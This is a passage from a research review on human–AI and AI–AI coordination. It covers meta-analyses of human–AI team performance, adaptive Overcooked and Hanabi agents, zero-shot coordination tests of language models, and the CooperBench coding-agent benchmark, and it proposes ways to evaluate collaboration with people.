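The same researchers returned to the question in October 2026, this time with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they had AI agents search for studies and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35). Teams came closer to synergy when the person and the AI did different parts of the task, but the studies differed in other ways too, so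 dividing the work may not be the cause. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so comparisons with the better member are still uncommon. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, but the results agree with their earlier work, which used almost entirely different studies, so a large error is less likely.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) question the pessimistic reading of the 2024 analysis. They found that only ten of its 74 papers gave people feedback on whether an answer was right. Without it, people can hardly learn when to trust the AI. Results were slightly positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study had compared the two conditions directly.

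Teams made up only of AI models can fall short as well. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had groups of four language models discuss questions for four rounds before voting. They measured the loss as

relative gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

On this measure, the hotel-review team above has a gap of 5%, and the bird team has a gap of −11% (a gain). The language models had gaps of 6.3% to 41.1% on standard benchmarks. Telling them which member was the expert didn't solve the problem, because they tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others'.

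In Overcooked, a team's score should be compared with the sum of its members' solo scores, because two cooks can make soup side by side. Suppose that in the Counter Circuit layout a person alone serves three soups in a game and the agent alone serves four. A team that serves five has beaten its better member, but two cooks who ignored each other and never collided could have served seven, so this pair mostly got in each other's way. If they served eight, they would have gained something from working together, perhaps by passing onions across the counter.

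Researchers could easily measure each cook's solo score by having the other cook stand in a corner. Simmons and colleagues already plan to record people's solo scores in Lunar Lander. In Forced Coordination and Hanabi, one player can't do the task alone, so the nearest substitute is to compare the team with pairs of people.

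## Is a single game with a fixed partner the right test?

A team's score also depends on how long its members have worked together. Strict zero-shot coordination fixes both policies before the agents meet, then scores a single game. People may change how they play within minutes, and they often keep the same partner for months. Many trials with people allow only a brief meeting, such as the single game per agent in the November 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on people and AI, of which only 11 covered more than a single episode.

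### What a single game leaves out

In the lever game, the right choice for strangers depends on whether they play one round or many. In a single round, they should pull the 0.9 lever. If they play many rounds and can see each other's choices, each can start with a randomly chosen higher-reward lever. Whenever their choices don't match, each flips a coin to decide whether to stay or copy the other's last choice. They match once one stays and the other copies, which has a 50% chance of happening each round, and then they keep that lever.

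This pair scores nothing in about 1.8 rounds on average and 1.0 in each of the others. Choosing the 0.9 lever gives up a tenth of a point every round, so a pair that starts by guessing scores more if the game lasts at least 18 rounds. The best opening therefore depends on how many rounds the partners will play together.

The two players learn each other's choices and correct their early mistakes. In a longer partnership, each could also teach the other and adapt to the other's habits. For example, a Hanabi player could keep using a certain hint until the partner understood it, and a cook could learn to step aside before the agent came round the counter. A test that ends after one game gives an agent little reason to try any of this.

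### Who is adapting?

A team can improve for several reasons:

- The agent reacts within a game. Its policy stays fixed but takes account of what the partner has done so far, as in fictitious co-play.
- The agent learns across games. It carries something over from earlier games, such as a retrained network or a record of play.
- The person learns the agent's habits and works around them.

People in the trial by Carroll and colleagues learned to work around self-play agents, but such learning may not show up in a team score. In a more recent Overcooked study, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the team score stayed flat over repeated games with an AI, while people delivered a growing share of the dishes. The agent could do most of the work alone, so this change did not visibly affect the score.

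### Hanabi agents that keep training

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, made an early attempt to measure learning across games. They paired Hanabi agents with unfamiliar partners and let the agents continue training while the partners stayed fixed. Their measure, *adaptation regret*, adds up how far the agent falls short of the best possible score:

R(T) = T × C* − E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T]

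Here T is the number of games, C₁ to C_T are the scores in those games, and E is the average over repeated trials. C* is the best possible score, which the researchers set at 25.

Suppose one agent always scores 15, while another starts at 5, gains 3 points a game and levels off at 23. The steady agent has lower total regret after seven games (70 versus 77), but the improving agent's total is lower after ten (83 versus 100).

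In the experiments, all the agents needed millions of games to adapt well to partners from other training methods, and even careful tuning didn't bring this below thousands. The off-belief agent eventually scored highest, but agents trained with independent Q-learning, a basic method, often adapted as quickly at first. With the most varied partners, the two started with equal scores. The independent Q-learning agent was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, and the off-belief agent overtook it only after 200,000.

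These results are now mainly of historical interest, because none of the agents was trained to adapt quickly. They still show that a good first game doesn't guarantee fast learning. They also rule out this kind of retraining for an agent working with one person, who will never play thousands of games.

### Coordination transformers

Newer methods leave the network unchanged and give it a record of the partner's behaviour. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which takes the last five games as input.

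The researchers trained the transformer using 36 simulated partners with hidden preferences, as in the method of Yu and colleagues, and a best response to each. Given five games between one partner and its best response, the transformer had to predict what the best response would do in a separate kitchen situation. It couldn't succeed just by continuing the recorded games, so it had to infer the partner's preferences from them. With a new partner, it starts with no recorded games and gains one after each game they play.

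The researchers tested the transformer over 50 consecutive games with each unseen simulated partner. It averaged 68.8 points across five kitchens, while the hidden-preference agent of Yu and colleagues averaged 56.2, or 56.3 when retrained during play. The transformer improved over about the first 15 games and then held steady. Its advantage was largest where partners could reasonably want different things. In a Coordination Ring kitchen with several recipes, it scored 46.0 to the other agent's 29.4, but in the ordinary version of that kitchen it did no better.

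When the researchers switched the partner without warning, the transformer took one to six games to recover. That is quick compared with retraining, but slow if a person changes plan mid-game.

In the human trial, 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four agents in the ordinary Coordination Ring. They averaged 63.5 points with the transformer and 53.0 with the next best agent, and half of them chose the transformer as their favourite. These averages combine all eight games, so they don't show whether the transformer learned quickly or was better from the start.

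People's impressions don't settle this either. Nine participants described the transformer as adapting to them, but three said something similar about an agent that only imitated other agents' play and had no memory. One of the three wrote that it "learns very fast". Since this agent couldn't learn, the participant had probably learned how to work with it.

### Recognising a strategy during the game

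*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent, TALENTS, that updates its estimate of the partner at every timestep. It works like this:

1. A network compresses records of simulated agents' play into a few numbers that help predict their next actions.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar records. Each group represents a strategy, and one kitchen had 11 of them.
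3. The agent trains with simulated partners from each group and receives the partner's group as an input.
4. In a new game, each group predicts the partner's next action. Groups that predict well gain weight, and the agent plays its learned response to the group with the most weight.

After each action, the weight w of a group changes in two stages:

w′ = w × p^η, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

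new w = (1 − α) × w′ + α / K

Here p is the probability of the partner's actual action under the group, and η controls how strongly one action affects the weights. The second line spreads a share α of the total weight equally over all K groups.

This sharing lets the agent notice when its partner changes strategy. Without it, a group that predicted badly for half the game would have almost no weight left and might need the other half to recover. The researchers set α to 0.4, so with 11 groups no weight could fall below about 0.036. To test this, they replaced the partner halfway through a game of 2,400 timesteps. A version without sharing failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

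The gains with simulated partners depended on the kitchen. In an open kitchen, agents trained with partners of varied preferences scored 842, compared with 470 for an ordinary best response to the same population. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were nearly equal, at 648 and 640. In a kitchen that forced the cooks to divide the work, TALENTS did worse, scoring 57 compared with 79.

In the human trial, 119 participants each played one four-minute game with each of three agents. They scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other two. But the trial did not include a version of TALENTS with its updating switched off, so some of the advantage may come from better training rather than from recognising people's strategies.

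### Partners out of sight

An agent has less information about its partner when it can't always see them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies a cooking game in which each player sees only a 7 × 7 area around their own character. The agent estimates its partner's current position and where the partner will be up to 20 timesteps later. It also predicts the partner's actions over the next nine timesteps and the partner's tendencies further ahead. The simulator supplies the correct answers during training, but during play the agent relies on its own observations.

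The method also improves the simulated partners used in training. One network sees both players' views and learns to tell different styles of play apart. It then helps train a second network that sees only one view. In an open kitchen, better simulated partners alone raised the average score from 163.3 to 181.6, the estimates alone raised it to 183.1, and the two together raised it to 249.0. When the researchers blanked out the estimates during play, scores fell most with the partners that were hidden most often, as we would expect if the agent was using the estimates to keep track of its partner.

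Yang and colleagues had 66 people play one two-minute game with each of three agents. The new agent averaged 476.0 points, compared with 370.4 and 355.7 for the others, and 48 people ranked it first. These results are strong evidence that the new agent was a better partner in a first game, but they don't show whether it would improve in a second.

### Partners who adapt back

Adapting to a person is harder when the person is adapting too. Suppose a person and an agent have to make the same salad, and each switches to whatever the other made last time. If they start with different salads, they will keep swapping and never match.

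In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 result by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. They therefore focus on partners that adapt in a limited way. They first train simulated partners to adapt to several fixed agents, then freeze those partners' networks and train the final agent with them. The frozen partners still react to what the agent does, so the agent can learn when to wait and when to take the lead.

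In a trial, 25 people had to settle on one of three recipes over repeated games, and teams succeeded more often with this agent than with the alternatives. This training is closer to working with people, though people may adapt in ways that the simulated partners don't.

### What each test can detect

The table shows which kinds of adaptation can affect the result of each test.

| Test | Agent reacts within a game | Agent learns across games | Person learns the agent |
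|---|---|---|---|
| One-round lever game | No | No | No |
| Ordinary cross-play or human proxies in Hanabi and Overcooked | Yes | No | No |
| Continued training in Hanabi (Nekoei and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 games with a simulated partner (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| One game per agent with people (Yang and colleagues, TALENTS) | Yes | No | Only during that game |
| Eight games per agent with people (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

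A test that allows every kind of adaptation still needs a way to tell them apart. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) took a step toward this by having people play two 40-second games with each agent and scoring each separately. The best agent's teams averaged 26 points in the second game, significantly more than the other agents' teams. But the participants had also had more practice by then, so a higher score in the second game wouldn't by itself show that the agent had learned.

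### The case for testing first meetings

Defenders of the zero-shot test can reply that first meetings matter most where mistakes can do serious harm. Two cars at a junction may never meet again, and if they crash, they get no second round in which to learn. Hu and colleagues introduced the problem with driverless cars, which fit the test well. A poor start can also end a longer partnership early if the person gives up on the agent.

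A good opening policy may also make later adaptation easier, because a team that avoids early disasters has more useful experience to learn from. The evidence from Hanabi is mixed. The off-belief agent reached the highest final score, but one of its test partners was also an off-belief agent, which probably helped. Agents trained with other-play adapted less well than ordinary versions of the same agents. A zero-shot test therefore seems right for brief or dangerous encounters, but it is a poor substitute for measuring how well an agent learns.

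### What a study over many sessions would measure

A longer study should report the results of each game separately, to show how well a team starts, how fast it improves and where it levels off. Simmons and colleagues' planned Lunar Lander study will collect enough games to plot this progress, although the analysis they plan averages them.

After several sessions, the researchers could erase the agent's record of its partner. If the score dropped, the agent had learned something useful about that person. In another group, they could pair the agent, reset to its opening policy, with someone who had practised equally long with a different agent. If this pair scored lower than the original person and the reset agent, the original person had learned something about this agent, not just about the game.

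Researchers should also have people play alone at regular intervals. Moghaddam and Alipour want studies to compare the team with its better member in every episode and to track whether people rely on the AI only when they should. They warn that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the knowledge that made a person useful to the team. A rising team score could hide that loss until the person had to work without the agent.

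Finally, the researchers should change the agent partway through, as a software update might. An update that improves the agent's play with strangers could still disrupt the habits a regular partner has spent months building. The study should measure how long the team takes to recover.

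## Do the lessons hold for agents that use language?

Most of the agents discussed so far are small networks that can play only one game and can't use language. Large language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, and a developer can explain a new task to one in a paragraph. Companies now use these models as agents that may have to share work with people or other firms' models.

Strict zero-shot coordination assumes that partners have no shared names for the parts of a game, but language agents are given a description in which everything has a name, so they can look for focal points as people do. Whether to use human data also matters less for these agents, because language models are already trained on text about how people drive, cook and play cards. That knowledge has limits, as DeepSeek-R1's low two-player scores with the Hanabi proxies showed. Agents that can talk to each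 other can also agree on a plan instead of guessing it.

An agent that uses language still has to judge whether a stranger will understand a signal as intended, and its success with other agents may not predict its success with people.

### Small games without conversation

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests language models in nine games simple enough to show why a pair fails. A *text agent* reads the situation and chooses one move at a time. A *code agent* writes a program for both players before the game starts. Both kinds of agent had instructions to aim for a good score with independently made partners.

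One of the games, Cat & Dog, closely resembles the card game that Meta AI used to explain off-belief learning, with a cat or a dog in place of the card. The pair wins 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal. As in the card game, strangers do best if Alice gives up the points, which leaves them with 5.

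In Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C. Choosing B earns 8 points with any sensible partner. Using A and C as a code for the card can earn 10 points. In the original game, only one of the two possible codes works perfectly, but in a symmetric version both do. The table shows average scores for programs written by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

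| Game | Both roles from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models | Safe strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |

In Cat & Dog, programs written by different models scored about 0 together, the average they would get if each picked its code by tossing a coin. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with one another but −1.63 with other models' programs, so testing them only with one another would not have revealed the poor coordination between models.

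Text agents had similar trouble. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was more sensible, then used the light to mean "cat" anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that a light naturally meant "dog". Both models had enough information to see that they might interpret the light differently.

The results for Tiny Hanabi show that shared labels can help or hurt. In the symmetric version, nearly all the programs used alphabetical order, with A for card 1 and C for card 2, and beat the safe score of 8, which methods that ignore labels would have scored. In the original version, only the reverse code scores 10, but some programs still used alphabetical order, and the average across models fell below the safe score. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

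Much the same happened in a game where players could coordinate by all choosing the lever with the highest reward or all choosing one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

Human knowledge seems to help most in a game called Hint-Guess, where one player shows a card from their hand to tell a partner which of the partner's cards is the target. Suppose the partner holds a red card and a blue one, the target is blue, and the first player has only red and green cards. Showing red would point to the red card, so the first player shows green, and the partner can work out that the target is blue. Text agents handled such cases about as well as people had in an earlier study, and used the same kind of reasoning. The agents played with each other rather than with people, but their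 performance is still better evidence of humanlike coordination than a high score reached with an arbitrary code.

#### Do stronger models do better?

Newer and larger models aren't reliably better at Cat & Dog. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always played the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. The researchers also tested three newer models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The table shows how often each model removed the wall when playing Alice.

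| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped all three. It had made two smaller models worse, because those models became more likely to imagine a convention their partner didn't share. The older GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these models now have successors, so the percentages will date quickly, but they give little reason to expect general progress alone to fix the problem.

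#### Telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions

The researchers then added a short text to the instructions, telling the agent to reject any plan that relies on a code or a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. They call this text a *coordination-friendly definition*. It is close to the idea behind other-play, stated in plain language. In Cat & Dog, the average score for programs by different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and text agents consistently chose the safe 5.

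The same advice lowered scores in a ten-round version of the game, where partners can find out which code works and then keep using it. Without the advice, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.80 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71 when paired with copies of themselves. With it, both scored exactly 50 because they played safe in every round. The advice suits a single meeting but discourages partners from learning about each other. It also did not raise scores in a cut-down version of Hanabi.

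### Sharing a map

Agents that can talk could simply settle on a code. Whether they manage to depends on what they think to discuss. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested this with 32 models in mazes of six by six squares:

1. Each of two agents gets a copy of the maze with about half of the squares hidden. Together, the copies show everything.
2. The agents exchange messages in any form they like, for up to 50 turns. They have to agree on every move.
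3. Another language model reads the conversation and extracts the route, which a program checks against the real maze.

The score gives credit for partial progress:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that stops 2 steps short on an 8-step path scores 0.75. The researchers also gave single agents both half-maps, to separate the difficulty of combining the maps from the difficulty of working with a partner.

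Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone. Larger models and those built for reasoning tended to do better, but how well a model worked alone did not reliably predict how well it worked in a pair. Grok-3, for example, did worse in pairs than the smaller Grok-3-mini. Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones often had the largest drop in performance when paired.

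Some of the failures were simple. In one game, the first agent gave positions as row and column, while its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings agree.

It also mattered who spoke first, as results for OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini show:

| First to speak | Second to speak | Average score |
|---|---|---|
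| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 |

When o3 sent the first message, it set out a full coordinate system and asked about the squares it couldn't see. When GPT-4.1-mini went first with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time. In another experiment, o3 wrote only the first message, and then a second copy of the weak model took its place. That one message improved the results substantially.

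Davidson and colleagues suggest that the order could matter with people too, since a person usually starts the conversation. If so, a vague request could lead a capable model to work vaguely. This is plausible, but the experiments involved no people. Without human pairs for comparison, we also can't tell how much of the gap comes from poor collaboration and how much from having to agree on every move.

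### Sharing a software project

Developers already use several coding agents on the same project. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with 652 tasks. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same open-source software. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy and can send messages but can't see its partner's changes. A program then merges the two versions and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

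In the January version of the study, GPT-5 completed 48% of the tasks when one agent built both features, but 28% when two agents shared the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 47% to 26%. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

Talking didn't significantly raise the success rate, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. It did help them avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the two versions conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents that agreed on who would edit which lines could still fail because they never discussed what the code should do.

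The researchers read 50 failures and judged the main cause of each. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would do nothing. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for instance because a question went unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one agent that received an urgent warning about a conflict, acknowledged it, and added the conflicting code anyway.

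In the version of the study presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three out of ten under the same constraints. Splitting the work therefore doesn't make these tasks too hard for everyone. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed together about half the time. This is strong evidence that the agents of that generation lacked something human pairs have.

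#### Newer scores

Later work has raised the scores a great deal. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents turn repeated failures into rules for the team. One rule requires anyone who changes shared code to get a review and show up-to-date test results. Once the team approves a rule, the software that runs the agents helps enforce it, including for agents that join later.

With these rules, pairs completed 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks (79.1%), compared with 59.1% for the best released system in which agents work as equals. On 47 tasks where every setup used Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary pair completed 13, a single agent 26 and a pair with rules 28. The lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but the pair with rules completed more than twice as many tasks as the ordinary pair.

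Du and colleagues left out 183 of the original 652 tasks because they were broken. If no agent could have passed those tasks, a January success rate of 28% on the full set would be about 39% on the rest. The single agent's rate would rise from 48% to about 67%, so the gap would remain.

### Do people and agents need the same abilities?

In January, Khatua and colleagues wrote that "effective human–AI and agent–agent collaboration rely on the same coordination abilities". This is a version of the stepping-stone argument for zero-shot coordination. The argument is more plausible here than in Hanabi, because people would notice these kinds of failures. A developer will have trouble with a partner that ignores warnings and breaks promises, whether that partner is a person or a program.

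But the study compares pairs of agents with pairs of people, and doesn't report how well a person and an agent work together. A mixed pair could score between the two, or above or below both. In CooperBench, neither partner can see the other's work, but a developer working with an agent can often inspect its code, ask for a correction or take over the difficult part. A person may therefore make up for a weakness that would cause a pair of agents to fail.

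Real driverless cars have also had the problem of the doorway robots, which work well with people but block each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* mentions a video of two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and got stuck because each tried to let the other go first. The same caution works well with human drivers, who tend to take the initiative.

The proposed remedies differ in how likely they are to help people. The team rules in *Relic* bind every agent in the team, and the coordination-friendly definition assumes that independent developers will adopt the same text, but a human partner may not follow the rules or adopt the text. In a separate experiment by Du and colleagues, new agents passed 25.4% of behavioural tests without inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. People would usually be closer to the agents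 that could only read the rules. A clear opening message like o3's seems more likely to help a human partner, since it requires no prior agreement.

Researchers could test the premise by replacing one agent in each CooperBench pair with a developer. If the models that work best with other agents also work best with developers, the benchmark would be a useful substitute for human trials. If the models rank differently, the two kinds of collaboration depend on partly different abilities, even if the failures look similar.

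### Trials with people

The two main studies of language agents with people tested different kinds of work. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a harder version of Overcooked that keeps running while the agent thinks. When language models chose each action by themselves, small models answered quickly but rarely did anything useful. Reasoning models took so long that the kitchen had changed by the time they answered. All of them did worse than a simple hand-written program.

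The researchers' solution, DPT-Agent, splits the work between fast and slow parts:

1. A hand-written program controls the cook at every moment, so the agent never stops to wait for the language model.
2. In the background, the language model reads the record of the game and describes what the person seems to be trying to do.
3. It also reviews the agent's own play and writes guidelines for improving it.
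4. The model then turns these notes into code that changes the program's rules while the game continues.

In a trial with 68 participants, DPT-Agent scored higher with people than other language-agent designs did, and people also rated it more highly. It had already done better than those designs with rule-based partners, so the test without people correctly identified the best design. As in earlier Overcooked studies, the best design was the researchers' own. We can't tell from this comparison whether DPT-Agent is a better partner than small networks trained with many simulated partners.

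Speed is a separate problem from understanding. A model may correctly work out that a person wants to serve the soup, but too late to help. Tests like Cat & Dog and the mazes can't detect this problem because they let agents take as long as they need.

*TeamBench* (2026) studies tasks that divide information and responsibilities among roles. Its human study had 40 sessions, in which people worked alone, with agents or in human teams. People working alone worked through the task directly, and human teams put more effort into finding out what the others knew. People paired with agents often just approved the agents' work quickly.

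Two agents can't reproduce this failure exactly, because it depends on how much a person trusts the machine and how tedious checking is. It also may not show up in the score, since a person who approves everything does as well as one who checks carefully if the agent happens to be right. *TeamBench* has 40 sessions spread over several set-ups, which is enough to show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is among people who use agents at work.

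### Measuring what people achieve with AI

If tests between agents miss such problems, benchmarks could instead measure how much people achieve with AI. The economic argument for this is that most benchmarks compare a machine working alone with a person working alone, so developers get credit for replacing people but little for building a system that asks good questions or helps its user learn. But it is hard to establish how strongly benchmarks influence development. A stronger argument is that testing the AI alone could never have produced the earlier finding that human–AI teams often do worse than their better member.

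A fuller evaluation would measure the quality of the work, the time it took, whether people learned anything, whether they accepted the AI's advice only when it was right, and how well the team recovered from misunderstandings. A first study could give developers real problems from open-source projects and compare four set-ups: the person alone, the AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The developers would also solve problems without help before and after the study, to show whether they had gained or lost skill.

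There are several objections to this proposal, with replies of uneven strength:

- **It is slow and expensive.** Researchers don't need people for every version of a model. They can first test the AI alone, then use simulated users to compare designs, and keep human trials for systems close to release.
- **People vary too much.** Researchers can measure participants' skill and allow for it, as other fields do. This works only if they recruit enough people, which makes the first objection worse.
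- **Good collaboration is a matter of opinion.** Errors caught and advice wrongly accepted are countable, and standard questionnaires can cover trust and effort.
- **Researchers in human–computer interaction already do this.** They have good methods, but many rely on interviews or trained observers and would be hard to apply to hundreds of competing systems.
- **Collaboration takes too many forms for one test.** Supporters largely accept this and would choose different measures for different work. Someone who supervises an AI needs to catch errors, while two partners writing together need to take turns smoothly.

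The plan to use simulated users deserves the most caution. Like human proxies in Hanabi and Overcooked, they let researchers run tests without recruiting people, but language models probably imitate too little of people's tiredness, moods and biases. Tests with simulated users that don't imitate boredom would miss the quick approvals in *TeamBench*.

#### Cost and repeatability

Tests between agents are much easier to run in large numbers. Davidson and colleagues collected tens of thousands of maze conversations, compared with the 40 sessions in *TeamBench*. They aren't free, however. At every turn, an agent has to read the whole conversation so far. If messages average K words and a conversation lasts T turns, the average amount to read, apart from the instructions, is

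K × (T − 1) / 2 words per turn

With 200-word messages and 50 turns, that comes to an average of 4,900 words per turn, or 245,000 per maze. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. Davidson and colleagues warn that many laboratories couldn't afford to repeat their study.

These tests also can't be repeated exactly. The same commercial model can give different answers to the same question, and its owner can withdraw it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* had to use Grok 4.5 for an added experiment, and run the comparison again, because Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer supported. Trials with people can lose their AI partner in the same way, and the same participants can't repeat a trial as newcomers. Saving the full record of each session would at least let others recalculate the results, and using an openly released model would let them repeat the trial with new people.
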